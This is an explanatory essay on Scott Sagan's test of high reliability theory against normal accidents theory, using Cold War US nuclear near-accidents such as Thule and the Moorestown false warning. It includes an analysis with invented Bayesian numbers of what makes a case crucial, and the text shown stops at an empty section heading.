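# Scott Sagan's test of high reliability theory on US nuclear weapons, and its use in studying the safety of AI laboratories

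## Two theories of why organisations have accidents

*The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the American political scientist Scott Sagan, examines how safely the United States handled its nuclear weapons during the Cold War. It focuses on nuclear command and control, which is the people, warning systems, communications and procedures involved in deciding on and carrying out the use of nuclear weapons and in preventing unintended use. According to the book's publisher, Princeton University Press, Sagan worked in formerly classified archives. He used what he found to compare two theories of accidents in organisations that run dangerous technology. Writers on the safety of AI laboratories now cite the book.

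The theories differ on how much good management can achieve. High reliability theory is the view that well-designed and well-managed organisations can run hazardous technologies with extremely few serious accidents. Normal accidents theory is the view that serious accidents are inevitable over time in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Sagan calls the first theory optimistic and the second pessimistic, in a passage that Borrie quotes in *A Limit to Safety*, a paper on nuclear risk for the UN's disarmament research institute.

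### Normal accidents theory

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the pessimistic theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The reactor's builder, Babcock and Wilcox, said that one valve had failed and the operators had then followed the wrong procedures. Perrow rejected that account in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). He extended his argument to chemical plants, ships and other hazardous systems in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984, revised 1999).

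*Book Review Normal Accidents*, an Ohio University course review of the book, describes the sequence. Two pumps stopped in the circuit that carries heat away from the reactor's own cooling water. Emergency pumps started, but they were pushing against valves that maintenance workers had closed two days earlier, and a repair tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown this. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to release it, then stuck open. The control panel light showed only that the valve had been signalled to close, so the operators thought it was shut while a third of the cooling water drained away. When emergency water began flowing in, they cut it back, as their procedures required, because their instruments suggested that a tank was about to overfill. More than half of the core melted. Perrow argues that any of the four initial failures would have been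 easy to deal with on its own, but that nobody in the control room could see how they had combined.

Perrow calls the property behind such surprises interactive complexity, meaning that the parts of a system can affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. It arises when parts sit close together, so a leak from one reaches another, or when one component serves several others, so its failure disables them all (engineers call this a common-mode failure). Designers often accept these links for efficiency, as when a chemical plant uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. Complexity also arises when operators have to infer the state of the machine from indirect readings. Perrow treats complexity as a matter of degree, and even in a very complex system most interactions are planned and visible.

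A system is tightly coupled when a failure in one part spreads quickly to the next, with little slack to stop it. Its processes cannot be delayed, their steps come in a fixed order, and there is only one way to get the job done. Most of the means of recovery have to be in place before anything goes wrong, whereas the staff of a loosely coupled organisation can improvise a repair.

A system can have either property without the other. In the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow describes a dam as tightly coupled but not very complex. A failure there spreads at once, but everyone understands it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since its departments affect one another in odd ways but it can usually find a substitute for an absent teacher or dean. The theory predicts inevitable accidents only in systems with both properties. Perrow put nuclear plants, nuclear weapons accidents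 and military early warning in that category on his chart.

Perrow calls accidents "normal" because of the kind of system they occur in, not because they are frequent. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he writes. Catastrophes are rarer than accidents, because an accident becomes a catastrophe only if other conditions are also present. After the gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None had coincided with the combination of wind, nearby population and missing warnings needed for a catastrophe. The theory gives no accident rate, so a few decades without disaster do little to refute it.

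The properties also require conflicting kinds of management. People close to a fault need the freedom to act on their own judgement when interactions are complex, because only they have much chance of working out what is happening. But tight coupling leaves no time for local experiments, and an operator who improvises in one place may wreck something elsewhere. Only the people at the top of the organisation can see the whole system, so tight coupling calls for central control and fixed responses. Perrow thinks it difficult, and perhaps impossible, to run an organisation both ways at once. He therefore recommends that some systems that could cause great catastrophes be drastically redesigned, made much smaller or abandoned.

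### High reliability theory

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, working at Berkeley from the mid-1980s, looked instead for organisations that ought to have had disasters and had not. They chose US air traffic control, the Navy's aircraft carriers and the operation of an electricity grid. A participant's account in the first chapter of *Organizing for Reliability* describes an opening workshop aboard the carrier USS Carl Vinson, where managers from all three organisations concluded that they faced the same challenges. The researchers then observed ordinary operations closely. Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, credits this ethnographic approach with reviving the study of high-risk organisations. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick became the group's best-known ally. Sagan also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky,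 who wrote about how societies learn to handle risk.

None of them supposed that people stop making mistakes. Sagan's summary, which Daniel Little quotes in *High reliability organizations*, is that proper design and management can compensate for human frailty and make an organisation considerably more rational than its members. Sagan finds four conditions for this in their work (some of them later disputed the portrait):

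- Leaders put safety first, pay for it and make the priority plain to everyone below them.
- The organisation builds in redundancy: backup parts, people or procedures meant to work when the first ones fail.
- Authority sits with the people nearest the danger, and a strong shared culture, continuous operations and constant training keep their decisions sound.
- The organisation learns by trial and error, and uses simulation where a real error would cost too much.

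The third condition is a direct reply to Perrow's dilemma. If a shared culture has given everyone on the front line the same habits and priorities, the centre can let them decide and still get consistent decisions.

The evidence for these theories lacks comparisons between organisations that had accidents and those that didn't. Perrow complains that accident investigators blame the conditions they find at a wrecked plant but never visit plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Researchers who study only successes are open to the same complaint, because redundancy and a strong culture may be just as common in organisations that failed.

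The Berkeley cases may also not contradict Perrow at all. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue from an engineering perspective that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. The designers split the sky into sectors that barely interact and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can likewise delay or divert their aircraft. Perrow himself says that air traffic control has become less tightly coupled over time. But Leveson and colleagues also criticise Perrow's chart for giving a whole industry a single position, and they cite a footnote in which he concedes that he may have judged some systems partly by how often they had accidents. If so, those accident records cannot provide an independent test of his theory. Sagan tested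 both theories on a single case, US nuclear weapons, where he thought the conditions favoured high reliability theory.

### Where the predictions conflict

That kind of comparison requires each theory to predict something a historian could look for in the records. The table condenses one by Sagan, which Borrie reproduces.

| | High reliability theory | Normal accidents theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Goals** | Safety is the leaders' first priority | Safety competes with other goals |
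| **Redundancy** | Backups make a reliable whole out of unreliable parts | Backups add complexity, hide faults and encourage risk-taking |
| **Authority and culture** | Front-line staff decide, and a shared culture keeps them consistent | Complexity and tight coupling need opposite structures, and military-style discipline conflicts with democratic values |
| **Training** | Constant practice and simulation keep performance high | Nobody can rehearse an accident that no one has imagined, or one too dangerous or embarrassing to stage |
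| **Learning** | Trial and error works, with simulation as a supplement | Blame, bad reporting and rewritten history spoil the lessons |

The pessimists can accept that leaders dislike accidents. They argue that even rational leaders may tolerate them, because leaders have other goals too and often do not pay for the damage. Perrow describes a large reinsurance company that discovered it was earning more by moving premiums between currencies than by insuring sensibly. It hired traders and cut its property inspectors. Fires and explosions increased, but the trading profits more than covered the claims, and the public bore the rest of the cost.

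The argument for redundancy depends on multiplying the failure rates of independent parts. If a pump fails once in 100 demands, and an independent backup fails equally often, both fail together once in 10,000. But suppose that once in 1,000 demands a single cause, such as a fire or a maintenance error, knocks out both. They then fail together roughly once in 900 demands, and adding a third pump exposed to the same cause improves that only to about once in 1,000. The benefit of redundancy therefore depends on independence, which is hard to establish in a system prone to accidents because of its hidden connections.

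Backups can do harm in other ways. When a backup takes over smoothly, people may not notice that the original has broken. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan, a safety committee had insisted on adding a piece of zirconium sheet, which did not appear on the blueprints. It came loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the fuel melted. People also change their behaviour when they know a backup exists. Leveson and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose joints had two rubber seals. The failure of the primary seal led to the failure of the secondary one, and faith in the backup had helped persuade managers to launch in the cold. A later paper by Sagan adds the problem of shirking. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) illustrates this with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed. It crashed, apparently because someone had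 installed switches upside down. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers was part of the reason nobody noticed.

Leveson and colleagues accept most of this but think Perrow concludes too much from it. For instance, engineers can remove a hazard, which may make the system simpler. The problems with redundancy are a strong argument against relying on backups, but a weaker argument that accidents are inevitable.

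On authority and culture, Perrow doubts that a civilian society would tolerate the isolation and intense discipline that military organisations use to produce uniform behaviour. Training can make an accident worse, as it did at Three Mile Island, where the operators did what they had been taught.

The evidence seems most mixed in the disagreement about learning. Wildavsky argues that without trials there are no new errors, and so less to learn from. Perrow replies that organisations often waste the errors they make. Investigators tend to blame the operator, since retraining an operator is cheaper than rebuilding a plant. Firms also keep quiet about their errors. Companies and trade associations refused Perrow's requests for information, saying "We do not want to wash our dirty linen in public." Even an honest warning can fail to reach the people who need it. In September 1977 operators at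 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio cut back their emergency water. Engineers at Babcock and Wilcox wrote memos urging the company to alert every plant with similar equipment, but the memos were still circulating inside the company when Three Mile Island's operators did much the same thing. Perrow found no cover-up, since the office responsible had simply had more pressing matters to deal with.

But his own book also contains a good example of learning that worked. Pilots and controllers had shunned the US aviation regulator's scheme for reporting near-accidents. In 1975 a new scheme began under NASA's supervision, with immunity for nearly everyone who reported, and it came to receive over 4,000 reports a year. So a well-designed institution can sometimes remove the obstacles of blame and secrecy, which is roughly what a high reliability theorist would say.

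### What Sagan added to Perrow

Perrow's original argument is mostly about structure. In what he calls the quintessential system accident, nobody has done anything seriously wrong, and the same accident could happen to an organisation that cared only about safety. Sagan paid more attention to what happens inside organisations. Perrow credits him with giving proper weight to the limits of rationality within them and to the interests of the groups that make them up.

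Sagan uses the "garbage can" model of Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen to describe the limits of rationality. He lists three features of the organisations it covers, in a passage reproduced in Milan's *The garbage can model* (2016). Their goals are inconsistent and ill-defined, and sometimes become clear only after a choice has been made. Their members do not understand how the organisation's own processes work or what caused past results. Participation is fluid, so whoever happens to attend a key meeting, informed or not, may settle the matter. Problems are then matched with solutions almost by chance. Sagan reads high reliability theorists as assuming nearly the reverse, that an organisation has clear and consistent goals and works hard to keep outside influences from disturbing them. The Brazilian teaching slides *Origens dos acidentes* record this as a "closed rational system".

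The political side of normal accident theory concerns the interests of groups within an organisation. The units of a large organisation have their own budgets, careers and reputations, so a unit may gain by hiding an error that the whole organisation needs to know about. In Perrow's summary of Sagan's findings, such interests made training ineffective, often prevented learning, and sometimes led people to draw lessons that made matters worse. Much of what the table lists under goals and learning comes from this political side, and very little of it follows from complexity and coupling alone.

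Perrow welcomed the additions and wrote that Sagan had brought the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity". Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that attempts to expand the theory with ideas such as interest groups and power end up replacing it. The objection has some merit. Perrow separates system accidents from the far more common accidents in which a component fails and people could have prevented the harm, and he uses production pressure and self-serving investigations mainly to explain the preventable kind. He counts Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill as preventable. If an air force unit covers up a mistake and the mistake recurs, that is evidence against the high reliability theorists' claim about learning. It does not show that complexity and tight coupling made the accident inevitable, because a unit in a simple, loosely coupled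 organisation might have behaved the same way.

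## Why Sagan chose nuclear weapons: the logic of the most-likely case

A single case, such as one country's handling of one technology, is usually weak evidence about a general theory, because the theory may fail there for reasons peculiar to that case. In a 1975 essay, *Case Study and Theory in Political Science*, the political scientist Harry Eckstein argued that some cases provide much stronger evidence than others. He called a case crucial if it could test a theory on its own, because the theory's success or failure there would be hard to explain away.

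A most-likely case is a crucial case in which conditions favour a theory so strongly that failure counts heavily against it. A theory that fails there will probably fail everywhere. This reverses the reasoning behind the other kind of crucial case, the least-likely case, in which conditions are so unfavourable that success counts heavily for the theory. Levy (2008), in *Case Studies*, calls the least-likely reasoning the "Sinatra inference", after the song about New York, because a theory that can make it there can make it anywhere.

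A theory gains little support from passing a most-likely test. Bennett (2022), in *Drawing Contingent Generalizations from Case Studies*, gives an example from the Ebola epidemic of 2014. The United States had ready money, spare capacity, agencies that could work together and a president who could order action alone. The World Health Organization had none of these. The United States mobilised and the WHO mostly didn't, as expected, so researchers learned little from the outcome about whether those four factors explain how governments respond. If the United States had failed to act, that would have cast serious doubt on the explanation.

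Levy's example of a good crucial case is Graham Allison's 1971 study of the Cuban missile crisis, one of the episodes Sagan also examined. Allison compared a theory that treats a government as one rational decision-maker with two others, which explain its actions by organisational routines and by bargaining among officials. A nuclear crisis should have suited the first theory best, but the evidence contradicted many of its predictions, and scholars became more confident in the other two. The same result would not have been surprising in a study of routine budgeting.

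### Sagan's argument

The Brazilian slides on Sagan's first chapter, *Origens dos acidentes*, head this part of the argument "a hard test for normal accidents theory". In Eckstein's vocabulary, that makes nuclear weapons a least-likely case for normal accidents theory and a most-likely case for high reliability theory. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Preventing an accidental nuclear war was among the highest priorities of US leaders.
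2. The military had ample money for backups, maintenance and training.
3. The people who handled the weapons lived under military discipline, went through intense training and were isolated from civilian society.
4. The leaders would share in the disaster, unlike the owners of a chemical plant who live far away from it.
5. High reliability theory treats conditions like these as favourable to safety, so it should succeed here if it succeeds anywhere.
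6. If it fails here, it is doubtful for organisations with less money, less discipline and less to lose.

In *The limits of safety*, Sagan argues that backups, discipline and trial-and-error learning did not make the US nuclear arsenal safe, and he doubts that they make other hazardous technologies safe either.

*Origens dos acidentes* also lists two reasons of a different kind. The first is that no accidental nuclear war or detonation had ever happened. This is an outcome, so it can't help show that the conditions were favourable, but it is a fair reason to start with more confidence in the optimists. The second is secrecy, which makes safety problems harder for outsiders to find.

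According to *Limites da Segurança*, a companion set of slides on the book's conclusions, Sagan began the study believing that a serious US nuclear accident was a remote possibility and that redundancy adequately protected complex systems. The research changed both beliefs. This account is evidence against the suspicion that he chose a case to suit a pessimistic conclusion and called it a hard test afterwards.

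### The asymmetry in numbers

Levy and Bennett both explain crucial cases in Bayesian terms. A researcher starts with some confidence in each theory and adjusts that confidence according to how probable each theory makes the evidence. The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose a researcher gives each theory a 50% chance of being right and considers no others. The case is favourable to safety, so high reliability theory gives only a 0.1 probability of serious near-accidents (events that could have led to a catastrophe but did not). Normal accidents theory gives 0.5. If the researcher finds serious near-accidents, the confidence left in high reliability theory is

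(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.05 / 0.30, or about 17%.

If the researcher finds none, the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.5, and confidence in high reliability theory rises only to about 64%. That is a gain of 14 points, compared with a drop of 33 if the researcher finds some. A clean record does little to distinguish between the theories because even a pessimist thought it quite possible in such a well-run organisation.

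Under both theories, near-accidents would be more likely in an ordinary case, with less money and weaker discipline. The second row of the table shows this effect.

| Invented case | Probability of finding near-accidents: high reliability theory | Probability of finding near-accidents: normal accidents theory | Confidence in high reliability theory if found | Confidence if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
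| Favourable | 0.1 | 0.5 | 17% | 64% |
| Ordinary | 0.4 | 0.8 | 33% | 75% |
| Favourable, but secrecy halves the chance of finding them | 0.05 | 0.25 | 17% | 56% |

In the ordinary case the reverse is true, and a clean record changes the researcher's view more than a bad one does. The last row shows the effect of secrecy if it hides near-accidents equally well whichever theory is true. A clean record is then even weaker evidence, since the files may be closed, but near-accidents that do come to light are as damaging to high reliability theory as before.

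The conclusion also depends on how confident someone was in high reliability theory to begin with. Someone impressed by the absence of any accidental detonation might start at 80%. Near-accidents in the favourable case would lower that to about 44%, which leaves the question open.

### The objection from complexity and coupling

The premises describe only how the military managed its weapons, not the structure of the system. Perrow had already placed nuclear weapons accidents and military early warning among the interactively complex and tightly coupled systems. Borrie describes the systems for nuclear alert and launch control in the same terms. *Eric Schlosser and the Illusion of Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a review in The Nation of Schlosser's history of US nuclear accidents, also calls the weapons systems complex and counts the people who manage them among the interacting parts. We should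 therefore expect accidents based on Perrow's own variables, so it is odd to call this a hard case for his theory.

Sagan's closing pages add to the difficulty. In a passage that Milan (2016) reproduces in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan writes that the military organisations "performed with more success than we should have reasonably expected." The country had given them a very demanding job and required them never to have a serious accident. If a reasonable observer should have expected worse, conditions were not so favourable to safety after all. Sagan could answer that he made this judgement after the research, when he had come to accept the pessimistic theory.

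High reliability theorists can't easily use the objection to excuse a failure, because they had already said their theory covered this kind of technology. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991), which set the agenda for the Berkeley research, starts from the puzzle that some organisations run tightly coupled, interactively complex technologies far more reliably than organisation theory predicts.

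Suppose complexity and tight coupling raise the probability of near-accidents under normal accidents theory from 0.5 to 0.8, while the probability under high reliability theory stays at 0.1. Finding near-accidents now lowers confidence in high reliability theory to about 11%, instead of 17%, and finding none raises it to about 82%, instead of 64%. Near-accidents are more damaging to high reliability theory because its rival predicted them more firmly. But a clean record would also have been strong evidence for high reliability theory, so much of the asymmetry is gone, and the case looks more like a direct comparison of two theories that disagree sharply.

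This seems to conflict with Levy, who says that a most-likely case gives the most leverage when it is also a least-likely case for the rival theory. Bennett goes further and says that the strongest reason to narrow a theory's scope comes when the theory and all its rivals predict the same outcome and all are wrong. In the two-theory arithmetic, such a result would not favor either theory. If near-accidents had a probability of 0.1 under both, finding them would leave the researcher's confidence in each theory at 50%.

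The conflict mostly disappears once the two steps of the argument are separated. The arithmetic compares two theories on nuclear weapons alone, whereas Levy and Bennett are also concerned with how far the result applies to other cases. If even Perrow's theory had implied that nuclear weapons would be safe, near-accidents there would suggest that hardly any hazardous organisation is safe, for some reason that both theories had missed. If nuclear weapons are exactly where Perrow expected trouble, near-accidents there are much weaker evidence about simpler or more loosely coupled systems, and high reliability theory might still be right about those. So the objection doesn't undermine Sagan's fifth step, but it seriously weakens the sixth. The failure carries over to organisations that have weaker management and are at least as complex and tightly coupled, and many hazardous organisations don't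 fit that description.

Normal accidents theory gives no accident rate, so it can't settle whether 0.5 or 0.8 is the better number. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* also points out that a clean record never rules out a future accident. Sagan's search method favours the higher figure. According to *Origens dos acidentes*, Sagan worked out when and where normal accidents theory implied danger, then looked in the records for safety problems at those points. He therefore examined the organisation at the moments least favourable to the optimists, though the organisation as a whole may have suited their case.

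### Whether the management was as favourable as it looked

Nuclear command and control did not clearly meet all four of high reliability theory's conditions. Its leaders cared about accidents and it had plenty of redundancy, but the decision to use nuclear weapons was supposed to stay with the president rather than with people on the front line. Staff could learn routine maintenance by trial and error, but not nuclear war. An optimist could blame a failure on either gap instead of on the theory, and a crucial case is supposed to rule out that explanation.

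This objection has partial answers. The military ran many exercises, which the theory accepts as a substitute for real errors. Although the use of weapons was centrally controlled, people on the spot still made many safety decisions, such as whether to believe a warning on a screen. But the case fits the theory less closely than the argument needs, so it would be fairer to call it favourable than the most favourable imaginable.

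Sagan's conclusions also cast doubt on the first and third premises. According to the summary in *Limites da Segurança*, he concluded that rigid discipline can frighten people into hiding what went wrong, and that middle managers with other priorities make many decisions that leaders never see. If so, discipline was partly a hazard, and the leaders' concern for safety did not always reach the people doing the work.

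That doesn't invalidate the test of high reliability theory. Whether a case is most-likely depends on what the theory predicted beforehand, and in Sagan's version of the theory, discipline and committed leaders were advantages. If discipline did harm, the theory was wrong about it. But the possibility that discipline does harm is another problem for the sixth step, which assumes that less disciplined organisations will be less safe. Managers in a civilian organisation may hear about mistakes sooner if their staff aren't afraid of them.

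### Objections to crucial cases in general

Many of these difficulties apply to any crucial case. A researcher who calls a case most-likely has to rank it against other cases before knowing the result, and scholars may disagree about the ranking. Nuclear weapons are among the best-funded cases but also among the most complex, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. Levy proposes that researchers specify in advance what evidence would make them accept or reject the theory. Sagan partly does this in his table of opposing predictions, but he doesn't specify there how many near-accidents would be enough to reject the theory.

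A second difficulty is that few theories in social science are deterministic. Levy notes that if a theory says certain conditions are sufficient for an outcome, one well-measured case with the conditions but without the outcome can falsify it. A few such cases can falsify a claim that the outcome nearly always follows. High reliability theory is looser than either, since it predicts very few serious accidents rather than none, so an optimist can always concede one or two without giving up the theory. Levy restricts crucial cases to theories with fairly precise predictions and cases with little measurement error, and neither theory of accidents meets the first requirement well.

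The researcher may also misread the case. Suppose a historian looking for serious near-accidents sometimes mistakes harmless incidents for them, which raises the probability of finding them if high reliability theory is true from 0.1 to 0.3. If the probability under normal accidents theory is still 0.5, the finding lowers confidence in high reliability theory only to about 38%. The change from 0.1 to 0.3 probably matters more than the choice between 0.5 and 0.8, since a most-likely case gets its strength from the first probability being small. Sagan reduced the risk of misreading by working from archives instead of relying on historians who might have sorted the facts to suit their own views, but this did not protect against the influence of his own views.

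Defenders of the method reply that one case can contain many observations. Levy recalls that the psychologist Donald Campbell, writing with Julian Stanley in 1966, dismissed single cases because they offer too many possible causes and only one outcome. Campbell withdrew the criticism in 1975, arguing that a theory that explains one aspect of a culture also makes predictions about dozens of others, any of which could prove wrong. Sagan could check predictions about goals, redundancy, authority, training and learning, across several decades and many units. Levy also quotes Gerring's modest claim, in *Case Study Research*, that crucial cases offer the strongest evidence a single non-experimental case can provide.

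More recently, Beach and Pedersen have argued, as Rohlfing reports, that tracing causal mechanisms makes no sense in most-likely and least-likely cases. A possible reason is that if the conditions for safety were present and safety did not follow, there is no complete causal chain between them to trace. But according to *Origens dos acidentes*, Sagan checked whether each supposed safety factor was present and then whether it affected safety. This method can show that a backup or a disciplinary rule did harm, even where it didn't produce the result the theory predicted.

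Knowing how a factor did harm also helps with the sixth step. Bennett argues that a theory that fails a most-likely case should have its scope narrowed, but that the failure alone does little to show which cases to exclude. To decide that, researchers need to know the mechanism and how common its conditions are. In Bennett's example, a voter backs a candidate because she is the voter's sister-in-law, a reason that explains very few votes. Darwin's study of a few bird species, by contrast, led to a theory about all living things. By the same reasoning, a failure that depended on keeping armed bombers in the air would tell us little about other organisations. A failure that arose because a unit hid its mistakes to protect its reputation could happen in almost any large organisation, whether or not it was complex and tightly coupled.

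## What Sagan found, and whether near-accidents count against the theory

Sagan used archives and interviews to follow particular safeguards, such as an alarm or a backup radar, through crises and accidents. He found no accidental nuclear explosion or accidental war, but many near-accidents. Later accounts often differ on the details. In those cases, *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war*, a list from the disarmament organisation Canadian Pugwash Group, uses Sagan's version because he cites original sources.

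### Two alarms during the Cuban missile crisis

Around midnight on 25 October 1962, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which rang automatically at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the klaxon ordering nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew the Air Force held no practice alerts at that stage of the Cuban missile crisis, so they believed war had begun. The base checked with Duluth, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop the aircraft.

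Most accounts identify the intruder as a bear. Beach (2014), a history blogger, doubts this and mentions a rumour that the intruder was a person arriving late. The wiring fault matters more than the intruder's identity, because it connected a fence in Minnesota to nuclear weapons in Wisconsin in a way nobody had intended, which is what Perrow means by interactive complexity. The ban on drills was a sensible precaution, but it made the false order more believable.

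A take-off alone would not have started a war. The fighters were there to shoot down bombers over North America, so something else would have had to go wrong, such as a pilot mistaking an American bomber for a Soviet one. But each aircraft carried a single pilot, whose training and determination were the only barrier to using the weapon, according to Racket's *The Duluth Minnesota Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War*, which includes an interview with Sagan.

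The false missile warning came on the morning of 28 October. The Air Force had turned a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, towards Cuba at short notice (some retellings put the radar in Alabama). Its operators were running a tape that simulated an attack when a satellite appeared on their instruments. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa*, they told NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, that a nuclear weapon would hit Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m. Nothing exploded, and the operators worked out what had happened.

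The Canadian Pugwash Group's list adds that overlapping radars, which should have confirmed or contradicted the warning, were not operating. Moorestown also had not received the routine notice of the satellite, because the office that normally sent such notices had other work during the crisis. That afternoon a newly opened radar at Laredo, Texas, reported another satellite as two missiles, and NORAD thought the report came from Moorestown.

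The radar and the tape at Moorestown both worked properly. Leveson and colleagues argue that many accidents in complex systems happen this way, through interactions among parts that have not failed. In their example, the Mars Polar Lander's software treated normal vibration in the landing legs as a sign of touchdown and shut off the engines too early. A backup for each part would not have helped in either case. Independent information might have helped at Moorestown, but the sources that should have provided it were missing that morning.

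### The bomber at Thule

Sagan's chapter on redundancy concerns the warning radar at Thule, Greenland. In November 1961 the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bomber force, lost contact with NORAD and the warning radars. The seemingly independent lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, the crew of a B-52 bomber near Thule contacted the radar station and confirmed that nobody had attacked it. The Air Force used B-52s near Thule as a backup that could distinguish a broken line from a Soviet strike.

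On 21 January 1968 the bomber doing this job caught fire. PS Audio's *Command and Control*, an account of the accident on an audio company's website, explains that seat cushions had blocked a heating vent and ignited. The crew bailed out, and the aircraft hit the ice seven miles west of the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Bomb designers at the time generally did not know whether their weapons would stay safe in such conditions.

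If one of the bombs had produced a nuclear explosion near the base, a sensor at Thule would have reported it. The radar station would have gone silent, and so would the aircraft whose job was to explain the silence. Commanders expected to see the same signs if the Soviet Union began a war by destroying the radar. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation adds that the flight routes the president had approved showed no bomber near Thule, so officials in Washington might not have thought of a crash.

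This is the best evidence in the book for the pessimists' prediction about redundancy. Besides failing, the backup created a new way for the warning system to produce a false alarm, because the Air Force had given one aircraft two jobs. An unarmed aircraft could have watched the radar just as well. But the episode doesn't show that every backup has this effect, and commanders could still have asked why the other warning radars detected no missiles.

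### Learning from false warnings

Sagan called his chapter on learning "Learning by Trial and Terror". The United States kept flying nuclear-armed bombers on routine airborne alert after a B-52 scattered plutonium over Palomares, Spain. It stopped only after another B-52 crashed at Thule two years later, though optimists can point to that decision as one clear lesson learned.

The history of missile warning is less encouraging. The confusion at Moorestown came from an object in space and a simulated attack, and each caused another false warning 17 years later. On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, registered a space object as a missile launched from a submarine, according to records published by the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents. Five weeks later, on 9 November, simulated data made NORAD's screens show 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching.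 The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* attributes this to the mistaken use of an exercise tape, while Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, traces it to simulation software that had entered the live system.

Bomber and missile forces went on alert, and the emergency command aircraft took off. Eight minutes after the missiles appeared, NORAD concluded that an "Attack Was Underway", according to a later release from the National Security Archive. Checks against radar and satellite data ended the alarm. On 3 June 1980 the screens showed another attack, but different command posts saw different numbers of missiles. Officers held a conference, looked at the raw data and found no launches, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. A single faulty computer chip had caused the false alarm.

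The defence secretary, Harold Brown, told President Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable but that "human safeguards" would stop them from getting out of control. Perrow could accept only the first claim, while a high reliability theorist could accept both. The mistakes of 1962 had clearly not led to a lasting cure for false warnings, but people may have learned to be more sceptical of what their screens showed.

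### Luck or good design

None of these events led to a nuclear explosion or a war, which is a difficulty for Sagan's argument. He infers that the safety system was only partly responsible, and that luck, individual good sense and people outside the organisation also helped. For example, when a US spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace during the missile crisis, the outcome depended partly on what Soviet fighter pilots did.

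High reliability theorists can read the same events as successes. Schulman, one of the Berkeley researchers, says that error is possible, if not constant, in hazardous organisations, and that dealing with it has been a major organising principle in some of them. On that view, a false alarm that officers catch within minutes is evidence of a good system. Leveson and colleagues say that Sagan's collection can be used to show either how lucky the world was or how robust the defences were. Sandman (2015), a writer on risk communication, finds the same split in everyday life, where safety professionals tend to take a near miss as a warning and everyone else tends to take it as reassurance.

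One way to decide between the readings is to look at what stopped each chain of events. An event favours the optimists if the chain was stopped by a safeguard planned for that purpose that would probably work again, and it favours Sagan if the chain was stopped by chance, such as where an aircraft happened to fall. The table applies this test to the episodes above and to one from Borrie, in which a B-52 dropped two hydrogen bombs over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961.

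| Event | In favour of planned safeguards | In favour of luck |
|---|---|---|
| **Volk Field, 1962** | The base checked the alarm with Duluth | An officer reached the runway in time |
| **Moorestown, 1962** | NORAD learned that nothing had exploded | The backup radars were off, and the warning was of a single strike minutes away |
| **Thule, 1968** | The bombs did not produce a nuclear explosion | Designers could not have promised this, and the aircraft missed the base |
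| **NORAD, 1979 and 1980** | Officers compared the screens with other data | Neither alarm came during a crisis as severe as 1962 |
| **Goldsboro, 1961** | The last safety device worked | All the others on that bomb had failed |

The false warning of June 1980 seems to favour the optimists most, since people followed a procedure designed to handle such warnings and it worked. Thule is the strongest case for Sagan. Goldsboro is harder to classify. Engineers fit several safety devices because they expect some to fail, so an optimist could say that redundancy worked. But a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion, and the designers had surely not meant to rely on it alone.

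Individual judgement is also hard to classify. Sagan treats it as having rescued the system, but high reliability theory predicts that well-trained people on the front line will make good decisions. An officer whose training leads them to doubt a warning is therefore part of the safety system, while one who has to defy procedure is better evidence for Sagan. Borrie cites a Chatham House study that found many cases of the second kind, in which only individual judgement at odds with the organisation or its equipment prevented the use of nuclear weapons.

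### How much the test depends on the prediction

With the earlier invented probabilities, 0.1 under high reliability theory and 0.5 under normal accidents theory, finding near-accidents lowered confidence in high reliability theory to 17%. If high reliability theorists expect errors and take pride in catching them, 0.1 is too low. Suppose the right figure is 0.45. Confidence after finding near-accidents is then

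(0.5 × 0.45) / (0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.225 / 0.475, or about 47%.

Finding none would raise it only to about 52%. However favourable the case was to safety, the test barely distinguishes the two theories, because they predict nearly the same thing.

Near-accidents can be stronger evidence for or against high reliability theory when we know how they ended. Suppose planned safeguards stop 90% of near-accidents under high reliability theory and 50% under normal accidents theory, and luck stops the rest. If confidence in high reliability theory starts at 47%, one near-accident stopped by luck would lower it to about 15%, while one stopped by a planned safeguard would raise it to about 62%. If the events are independent, it takes roughly three stopped by planned safeguards to offset one stopped by luck.

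So Sagan's case is much stronger if it rests on how the near-accidents ended rather than on the fact that they happened. A historian therefore needs to know about the successful rescues as well as the frightening cases.

### The dispute over what the optimists had claimed

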